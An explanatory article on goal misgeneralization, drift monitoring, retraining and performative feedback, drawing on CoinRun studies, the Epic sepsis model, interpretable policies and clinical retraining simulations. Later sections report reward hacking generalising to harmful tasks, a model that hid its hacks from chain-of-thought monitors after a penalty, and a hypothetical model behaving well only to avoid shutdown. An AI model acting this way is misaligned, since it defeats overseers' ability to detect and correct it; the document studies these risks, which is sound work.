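A drift monitor can reveal a wrong goal only through distinguishing cases, where the goal makes the agent behave in ways its designers didn't intend. Those cases must also change something the monitor records. They may not, because a shift can change what the agent ought to do while leaving most of its inputs looking familiar.

### A small change in the picture

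*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a proxy-distinguishing shift in terms of levels, which are the situations an agent might face. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount, C. A proxy-distinguishing shift raises the share of distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

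The paper proves that ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues a proxy goal when α is small. Suppose total reward on a level runs from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can accept a policy that always pursues the proxy. In deployment, that policy can then fall short of the best possible average by more than β · C. With ε at 1%, α at 0.5%, β at 80% and C at 0.9, it falls short by at most 0.005 in training and by more than 0.72 in deployment.

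In principle, such a shift is easy to detect. If α is 0.1% and β is 50%, a CUSUM that recorded whether each case was distinguishing would detect it within three or four cases, with one false alarm per 10,000 cases. But an operator can't record whether a case is distinguishing without knowing which proxy goal the agent might have learned. Real monitors record other things, such as the average of each input or the distance between new images and old ones.

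In a game image of 4,096 pixels, a coin might cover 16. Moving the coin changes at most 32 pixels, less than 1% of the image, but the agent may now need to stop or turn back instead of running on. New scenery could change almost every pixel without changing the right action. A monitor that compared whole images would react strongly to the scenery and might miss the coin's move.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

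*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether signals from the agent itself work better. One agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where it learned to run right and ignore the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as an expert. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places, and at each step it either chose its own action or asked the expert to choose.

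The researchers tried several signals for when to ask. Five used the agent's action probabilities, on the theory that an agent would be less sure what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Two came from an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns the smallest sphere that encloses the training data and treats points far from the center as unusual. One of these took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes just before choosing an action.

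They also trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. Their results are an unrealistic upper bound, because an operator couldn't normally train on the new conditions in advance. More help generally leads to more coins, so the researchers compared methods at the same rate of asking.

| What determined when to ask | Result | When the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
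| Action probabilities | Worse than random | Mostly at the far wall |
| Anomaly detector on the raw image | Slightly better than action probabilities | Not reported |
| Anomaly detector on the agent's features | About the same as random | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin |
| Chance | The baseline | Throughout the level |
| Helper trained on test levels, using the image | Far better than random | When the coin was in view |
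| Helper trained on test levels, using the agent's features | Far better than random | Mostly near ledges |

The agent collected more coins with every method than it did without help. But when it used action probabilities to decide when to ask for help, it rarely asked on meeting a coin in the middle of a level. It usually asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random did better because it brought in the expert earlier.

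How often the agent asked for help is also evidence against drift monitoring. The researchers set the thresholds for asking using the agent's action probabilities on training levels. A threshold that would have triggered a request on 20% of training steps triggered one on close to 20% of test steps. The agent's overall confidence had therefore hardly changed, so a monitor that tracked average confidence would have had little to detect. This evidence is indirect because the expert's help altered some of the runs.

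The helper that used the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent, so the image contained the information needed to notice the change. The helper that used the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often appeared in the test levels and the expert could guide the agent's jump.

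Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin. The agent could earn full reward in training without learning to detect it. This explanation fits the results, but a helper that did well by watching for ledges might not have learned to use information about the coin even if the features contained it. Training a simple classifier to find the coin from the features alone would test the explanation directly.

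If the explanation is right, other monitors that depend on a model's features would also miss what those features leave out. Nguyen and colleagues' label-free monitor compares versions of a model that all receive the same features, so a coin missing from those features would not cause the versions to produce different outputs.

Unlabeled images can still be enough for an agent designed to use them. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE that kept learning without reward information on levels where the coin had moved. A standard agent got stuck jumping against the far wall, but ACE went back for the coin.

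A simpler monitor could log how long each level lasts. A CoinRun level ends when the agent gets the coin, so an agent that misses it can stay stuck at the wall until time runs out. An operator checking the log would probably notice within a few levels. That is fast enough for a game, but the agent would already have made several mistakes. Many real tasks also end on time whether or not the agent has achieved the intended goal.

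*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, compared 23 methods in 19 game, navigation and robotics environments. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three. Action probabilities clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, whereas the detector on the agent's features had done better in the earlier CoinRun test. An operator therefore can't assume a signal that works in one setting will work in another.

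Danesh and colleagues also trained helpers under the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. This supports the idea that an agent's features can omit information a monitor needs. But the study tested whether agents can detect when a task is too hard for them, not when they have the wrong goal. Its CoinRun levels varied in difficulty but not in the coin's position.

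### What the Epic sepsis model learned

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model may also have relied on a proxy. One of its inputs was antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection. A model can use these orders to identify many patients with sepsis without giving doctors new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score for each patient, and repeated the analysis using only earlier predictions. The signs of treatment in the table are orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests.

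| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Later accounts have misreported the AUROCs as the share of high-risk patients the model identified. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% and then 53%. The middle figure should be 62%, and all three measure how well the model ranked patients. The confusion may have come from a news release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), in which the University of Michigan wrote that the model could identify a high-risk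 patient "87% of the time".

The correct figures also show that the model performed poorly. It flagged only a fifth of sepsis cases before any sign of treatment. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly what a hospital would get by flagging at random.

Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion rather than physiology. The researchers were more cautious. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan release that the team suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally.

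The caution is justified because sepsis is harder to predict earlier. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. When they excluded predictions made after treatment began, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model's drop was 60% as large as the Epic model's, so much of the Epic model's decline probably came from having less information. The rest is consistent with the Epic model relying on clinicians' decisions.

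The study covers one medical center. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), an Epic spokesperson responded that other organizations with different workflows had published positive results.

The second version depends less on clinicians' decisions. When Wong and colleagues excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognized sepsis, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the most common research definition of sepsis when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which clinical decision it used as the cutoff.

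Like the CoinRun agent, the first version may have relied on a proxy. If it used suspicion of sepsis, that usually accompanies sepsis but is absent in patients whose sepsis nobody has yet suspected. But a predictor doesn't pursue a goal, so its problem is closer to what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it.

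The timing also differed, because patients with unsuspected sepsis were there from the first day. The problem didn't need a shift to appear, and a drift monitor's baseline would already have included it. A team that tracked the AUROC of all predictions could have seen a steady 0.87. Kamran and colleagues found the weakness by taking predictions the hospital had already stored and checking how well they performed at the point when they could still have helped a doctor.

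### Recording whether the agent met its goal

Monitors that record outcomes can succeed where input monitors fail. An operator who logs whether the agent got the coin can notice the failure without knowing that the agent's goal is "go right". Suppose the agent misses the coin in 2% of levels before the shift and 50% afterward. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 levels would detect the change about seven levels after the shift.

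The alarm is that fast only if distinguishing cases are common. If the coin moved in only one level in 100, misses would rise from 2% to about 3%, and the alarm would take about 1,000 levels to go off. An average success rate is therefore a poor safeguard when a rare distinguishing case could cause serious harm.

An agent with the wrong goal can also succeed by accident. To estimate how many coins an agent would collect while ignoring them, Langosco and colleagues measured how often it picked up an invisible coin. An operator who counted these accidental successes as evidence of the right goal would underestimate how often the agent was pursuing the wrong one.

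Monitoring actions can also help, but counting them may not, because the CoinRun agent keeps running and jumping to the right much as it did in training. An operator would learn more by asking an expert what the agent should have done in the same situation. The expert could review levels chosen at random, which avoids relying on the agent's own signals. If the expert reviews one level in 100 and the agent plays 100 levels a day, it would take about a week to collect seven reviewed levels.

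Both methods require someone who can tell whether the agent did what its designers wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when nobody can. In its example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about the weather, but they have measurements only of temperature, rain and wind, not of sunshine. The trained system might report what it believes, or it might give whatever answers the evaluators would accept as true.

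Even if every evaluation is correct, the two systems can behave identically in training and may differ only on questions the developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee the honest system. A monitor that used the same evaluators would have the same limitation, so it could give both systems perfect scores after deployment even if one was wrong about sunshine every day.

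### Reading the goal before a shift

A person can look for a wrong goal in some simple agents without waiting for a failure. A decision tree chooses each action through a series of yes-or-no tests, so an inspector can see why it made each choice. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training such trees directly by reinforcement learning.

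The researchers tested SYMPOL on a small grid game in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the game consistently, but reading its tree at that point revealed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers later moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did neural-network agents whose rules nobody could read.

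*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The agent converts the screen into a list of objects and relationships, such as the distance between the two paddles, then uses a decision tree to choose its move. The tree showed that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and following the opponent's paddle. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball had a correlation above 99%.

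When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the scores of both this agent and standard neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the neural networks, another common way of inspecting an agent, had given false reassurance because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The researchers corrected the readable agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it, after which it could play both versions of the game.

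These examples only partly match goal misgeneralization, because an agent that gets stuck or plays at random is no longer competent. Reading the tree still gave the researchers an earlier warning, which matters if the first failure would be serious.

The method also works only if the tree is small enough to read. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, while the deeper trees that another method copied from neural networks averaged 292. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) reports that trees made from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and studies ways to prune them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) converts agents into compact programs that people can edit, and uses this to correct misaligned behavior in Atari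 games.

A readable agent may also perform worse. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL's tree scored −57 on average, compared with 241 for a neural network. Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that trees have serious limitations with complex inputs such as images and text. Delfosse and colleagues avoided much of that difficulty by taking nearly perfect descriptions of the objects from the game's memory. Outside a game, someone would have to build a system to recognize the relevant objects. If that system left out the coin, the tree couldn't show whether the agent would have gone for it.

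Developers of less readable agents might instead predict a wrong goal from how they trained the agent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* sets out to study this problem. Even an imperfect prediction could help with monitoring. A developer who suspected that an agent had learned "go right" could test it on levels with the coin elsewhere before deployment, then keep a separate record of such cases afterward.

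## Does retraining replace a wrong goal?

Retraining can usually correct an agent's behavior in the situations that the new training data cover. This is almost true by definition for Shah and colleagues, who count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They say a model has a capability if tuning it to do the task takes little time compared with teaching it from scratch. The agent's behavior is less certain in situations the new data leave out, where it may still pursue the old goal.

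Shah and colleagues also ran an experiment, Tree Gridworld, in which further training did replace a wrong goal. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing, and it never stops learning. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward, so the reward was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to spare the last few trees. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down and could earn no more reward.

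### How many distinguishing cases it takes

New training data don't have to include every situation the agent might meet. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and it then collected coins in any position. Langosco and colleagues got weaker results in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

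The share of distinguishing cases also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured what share ordinary training needed in three maze games. The table also includes the CoinRun result from Langosco and colleagues, who did not test any share between zero and 2%.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the right | 2% at most |
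| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys, even when there are too few chests to use them on | About 10% |

In routine retraining, distinguishing cases could easily make up less than 10% of the data. Suppose an operator retrains an agent on the past two years of cases, conditions changed a month ago, and half of the cases since then are distinguishing. Those cases make up only 2% of the data. Using just the last month would raise the share to 50% but cut the number of cases to a twenty-fourth. Retraining on too little data can go badly, as it did with the lung-transplant model that Schnellinger and colleagues refitted every quarter. The agents in the table were also learning from scratch, so retraining an agent that has already learned the wrong goal might take a larger share of distinguishing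 cases.

### Looking for the cases where the agent falls short

Minimax-regret training is meant to make better use of the rare levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. An agent's regret on a level is the highest possible reward minus the reward it gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels where that loses reward.

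The paper proves that if the agent and adversary perform well enough in training to bring the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, the agent's average reward after a shift is within ε of the best possible. This holds for any shift to levels the adversary could have chosen.

Real methods only approximate this. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The most advanced version also edited levels to make similar ones and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It performed well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

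Outside a game, an operator rarely knows the best possible reward. A more realistic version replaced it with the highest reward the agent had achieved on the level, and the level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. With this substitute, estimated regret is near zero on any level where the agent has never done well. The approach also requires running the agent repeatedly on chosen levels, so it suits agents that developers can test in a simulator.

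### Rewards in unfamiliar cases

Retraining on cases that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one doesn't help if the reward is wrong in those cases, and the minimax-regret results assume that it is right. If the operators of a CoinRun agent rewarded it for finishing the level instead of collecting the coin, training on more levels with the coin in the middle would only strengthen the goal of going right.

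Operators can find it hard to tell afterward whether a model generalized badly from sound feedback or learned from flawed feedback. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative even when that does harm, because it saw few harmful questions in training. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like that one. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent. Training on more harmful questions would fix the first problem, but with the same raters and instructions it could make the second one worse.

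Unreliable rewards are a current problem for language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards a model can game may reinforce misaligned behavior and lead to undesired generalization. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that, after fine-tuning on examples of hacking that did minor harm, successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the behavior carry over. Still, a few careless batches of retraining data could do more damage than the individual examples suggest.

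### What earlier training leaves behind

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* has the most direct evidence on whether a later goal replaces an earlier one. Its agents move through small mazes and earn a reward for reaching an object with a particular color and shape. The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then gave copies of each agent a second round of training on one of eight goals, for a total of 108 agents. Each round lasted 3 million steps.

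They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including some with colors and shapes that no agent had seen in training, in 100 mazes each. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in their training specified how to choose. The researchers scored each object for each agent using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.7% of the time. That figure covers nearly 300 agents, including others that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

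Agents kept their old goals after a second round of training on a new one. An agent trained to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still had a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. The two-round agents as a group showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the old goal also interfered with learning the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The retrained agent could already earn most of the reward by going for red.

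The researchers explain both effects with a simple model. An object's value V is the sum of the values of its features, and the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(V_B − V_A)).

Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a target T. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, each of the goal's two features gains (T − V) / 2. With a target of 2 and all features starting at zero, the values are as follows.

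| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of a red diamond | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The retrained agent in the middle row has reached its target for red crosses, so its training reward looks fine. But if it met a red cross and a red diamond together, it would choose the diamond 62% of the time. In some of the real runs, the reward didn't dip when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing. An operator who judged retraining by the reward would have seen no sign of a problem.

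The full model, fitted to all the agents, correctly predicted which object an agent preferred 88% of the time. A version that used only the last round of training was right 77% of the time. An agent's recent training is therefore a decent guide to its goals, but including its earlier training improves the predictions a good deal.

Well-designed retraining would probably work better than these results suggest. In the runs where the old goal persisted, the second round of mazes contained only the new goal object, so nothing in training discouraged the agents from pursuing the old one. According to the researchers' equations, putting the old object in the maze without a reward lowers the values of its features. In the example, the value of diamonds would fall and that of crosses would rise, while the value of red would change little because both objects are red. CoinRun levels with the coin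 in the middle have a similar effect, since an agent that runs past the coin misses the reward.

Retraining on recent data may therefore not be enough to replace a wrong goal. The data need to include situations where the agent could pursue the old goal and would lose reward by doing so. If no such situations arise for a few months, retraining on data from those months could leave the old goal intact, and the agent could pursue it when they recur.

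Hospitals mostly avoid this problem when they refit a risk score, because an ordinary refit estimates the weights from scratch. Retraining an agent is more like Bayesian updating, which starts from the old estimates. Developers could instead train a new agent from scratch on old and new cases together, but that would be very expensive for a large language model.

It's unclear how much of this applies to larger systems. The study used one type of neural network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each sequence of goals. Its agents had at most two rounds of training, and their goals were simple combinations of color and shape. Shape tended to matter more than color, probably because of how this type of network processes images.

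### Repairs that don't reach every setting

A late round of training can fix one kind of behavior in a language model without fixing another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more broadly. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acts on its own over many steps.

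An operator who retrained a model on chats and then checked it on chats would conclude that the repair had worked. More varied retraining data would help, but Shah and colleagues point out that it is hard to anticipate all the variety that will matter. Some conditions, such as the absence of a pandemic, never change during training, and any of them could become part of what the model learns.

They also describe a hypothetical model for which no amount of variety would be enough. It pursues the wrong goal but behaves perfectly in training because it has worked out that its developers would otherwise shut it down, so there is no bad behavior for the reward to penalize.

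### Training on what the monitor reads

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this "chain of thought" for problems. It could reveal a wrong goal before the model acts on it. But retraining can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, as Google found by accident when a penalty for reward hacking affected a model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes that run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end.

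Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126. A monitor that read the reasoning could have found 89 of the hacks at the start and 80 at the end. The number it found would have fallen by about 10% even though there were more hacks.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

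Operators should keep at least one monitor out of training. If they use the same signal to retrain a model and to check the result, an improvement in that signal could mean that the model's goal has changed or only that the model has stopped showing the wrong goal.

Avoiding a direct penalty may not be enough to protect the monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. They treat this control as an imperfect sign that a model will be harder to monitor. Developers may also miss the increase. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, but the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist when Google released the model.

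There is some evidence that retraining can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor again. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra round of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This training uses no monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. However, researchers had degraded these models on purpose, and a clearer chain of thought doesn't by itself correct a wrong goal.

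### Whether repeated updates make things worse

Researchers disagree about how repeated retraining on a schedule affects a model that behaves well at first. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal set out the case for concern in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Their "alignment drift hypothesis" is that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. "Drift" here means a change in the model's goals, not in its data.

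Bad copies of an agent can accumulate if tests miss them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and 1% of the good ones go wrong in each round of updates. If a test catches 90% of those and the developers repair them, about one bad copy gets through each round. Because the test never changes, it will probably miss the same copy in the next round too. After 100 rounds, about 95 copies would be bad, and the test results would show nothing unusual.

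Clymer and colleagues simulated a more complicated version with 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they went wrong and how easy they were to catch. The share of aligned agents fell more slowly than they expected. It fell with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped about as much between 100 and 1,000 steps as between 10 and 100. The least stable agents went wrong early, and many of them were caught and removed. The share fell much faster when the simulation started with fewer very stable agents.

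They also built a toy model of training against a detector. Each correction made the system more aligned but the detector slightly less reliable, much as in Google's accident. The system stayed aligned if fooling the detector had a large enough downside, such as interfering with abilities the system needed for its work.

They themselves object to the hypothesis on the grounds that hidden misalignment, like alignment, is a very specific condition. Random changes shouldn't favor it over alignment unless there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned, and they know of no test of that. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning seems mostly benign even though its training didn't reward honesty or harmlessness. In their own small experiment, continued fine-tuning hardly changed a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell, which the hypothesis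 doesn't predict. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or to matter little in practice.

A commenter on the post disputes the framing, arguing that today's models aren't aligned in a way that developers only need to preserve. If later training broke their fine-tuning, the commenter expects they would most likely revert toward the behavior of the underlying text-prediction model, which might be incoherent but probably wouldn't amount to pursuing a bad goal. The commenter also wouldn't call it drift if a model became coherently misaligned after reinforcement learning on task completion, because the training would have produced what the developers rewarded, which was something other than alignment.

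If Clymer and colleagues' worry is right, operators who retrain on a schedule should limit the number of updates and keep improving their tests. If the commenter is right, the number of updates matters less than what each one rewards. Better measurements may help settle the disagreement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common in a model, and notes that qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion.

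## What happens when the model changes the data used to check it?

A model's output can affect the data its operators later use to monitor and retrain it. This effect, called performative feedback, can make monitoring results misleading and the data less useful for retraining. For example, a hospital model predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays normal, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Similarly, when a lender's model predicts that an applicant will default, the lender turns the applicant down and never learns whether that person would have repaid.

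### When treatment makes a good model look bad

The blood pressure example comes from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If treatment protects half of those 30, only 15 flagged patients deteriorate. The model's precision appears to have halved, from 30% to 15%, though it flagged the right patients. Retraining on these records would lower the predicted risk for the kind of patient who most needs an alert.

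If staff then began to ignore the alerts, the measured precision would return to 30%, and the dashboard would show an improvement even though the model had stopped helping anyone.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real performance never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it flags) was wrong by about 40%, and its measured precision by about 65%. A monitor that compared predictions with recorded outcomes would have raised a false alarm.

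Feedback can also make a model's wrong predictions look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so these patients die without it. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for them, which matches the hospital's records. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

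### How much damage retraining does

Estimates of the harm from retraining on such data vary widely. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) divided a Boston hospital's intensive care records into ten periods. They trained a model to predict deaths in one period, simulated its use in the next by changing some of the recorded outcomes, then retrained it and repeated the process.

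In the mildest scenario, alerts prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. Even then, one retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity, the share of survivors the model did not flag, from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance roughly stabilized after one or two retrainings, but the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. In the published version of the study, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

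Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, found a much smaller effect. They studied CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. They used surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then simulated retraining at a range of these rates. A rate of 10% came closest to what they observed. Each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, though the changes added up over time.

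Vaid and colleagues found a larger loss at half that rate, which is surprising because their model caught 90% of deaths, so preventing 5% of those would change the recorded outcome for only about 4.5% of all deaths. They also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk would die of neglect. These added deaths among patients who looked healthy may explain part of the difference. Colacci and colleagues' figure is the better guide to an ordinary hospital because it is based on how clinicians actually responded, but it covers only one model and 100 alerts.

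One model's alerts can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated alerts for acute kidney injury, then trained a separate model to predict deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the alerts prevented half of the injuries they correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The mortality model's specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.63 without the alerts. A team that retrains a model therefore needs to know what other models the hospital has been using.

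Most of the studies so far concern correct predictions that prevent harm. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied wrong predictions that come true. In its simulation, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. Without this feedback, a model retrained each year did much better than one that was never updated, but with it, the retrained model did worse.

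AUROC was again a poor warning sign. As updates accumulated, the model flagged more and more patients who would have survived, but its AUROC on clean test data stayed stable because it still ranked patients in much the same order. Updating on only the past year's records was among the worst methods. Other researchers had found that this method worked best after the same hospital changed its records system, because it adapted fastest. A team that discards old data to keep up with drift may therefore be more vulnerable to feedback.

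Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when all the old data was kept, but did more harm when a moving window dropped old data. They also warn that a model's performance can appear to hold steady or even improve when measured against the corrupted outcomes. A silent trial, in which clinicians can't see the predictions, would not reveal the problem, because unseen predictions can't change anyone's treatment. Most of these simulations assume that people always follow the model, so they show the worst case.

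### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender's data on rejected applicants are missing rather than wrong. Its decisions can also change the outcomes it does record. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that if a lender charges a high interest rate because its model predicts default, the extra cost can cause the default.

Missing outcomes leave some errors uncorrected. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%. Its model puts one group's risk at 5% when it is really 30%, and another group's at 30% when it is really 5%. The lender makes loans to the first group, sees the defaults and can correct the estimate. It makes no loans to the second group, so it has no repayment data for correcting that estimate when it retrains the model. Even an accurate model can develop this error. If a small group happens to have unusually many defaults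 one year and its estimate rises above 20%, the lender stops lending to that group and no longer collects the data that would bring the estimate back down.

A model's own decisions could prevent retraining from correcting a wrong goal. For example, a lending model might learn to avoid a certain type of applicant instead of avoiding defaults. These two goals lead to different decisions about reliable borrowers of that type. Such borrowers may be common among applicants, but the model rejects them, so the retraining data doesn't show whether they would have repaid.

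### When retraining settles down

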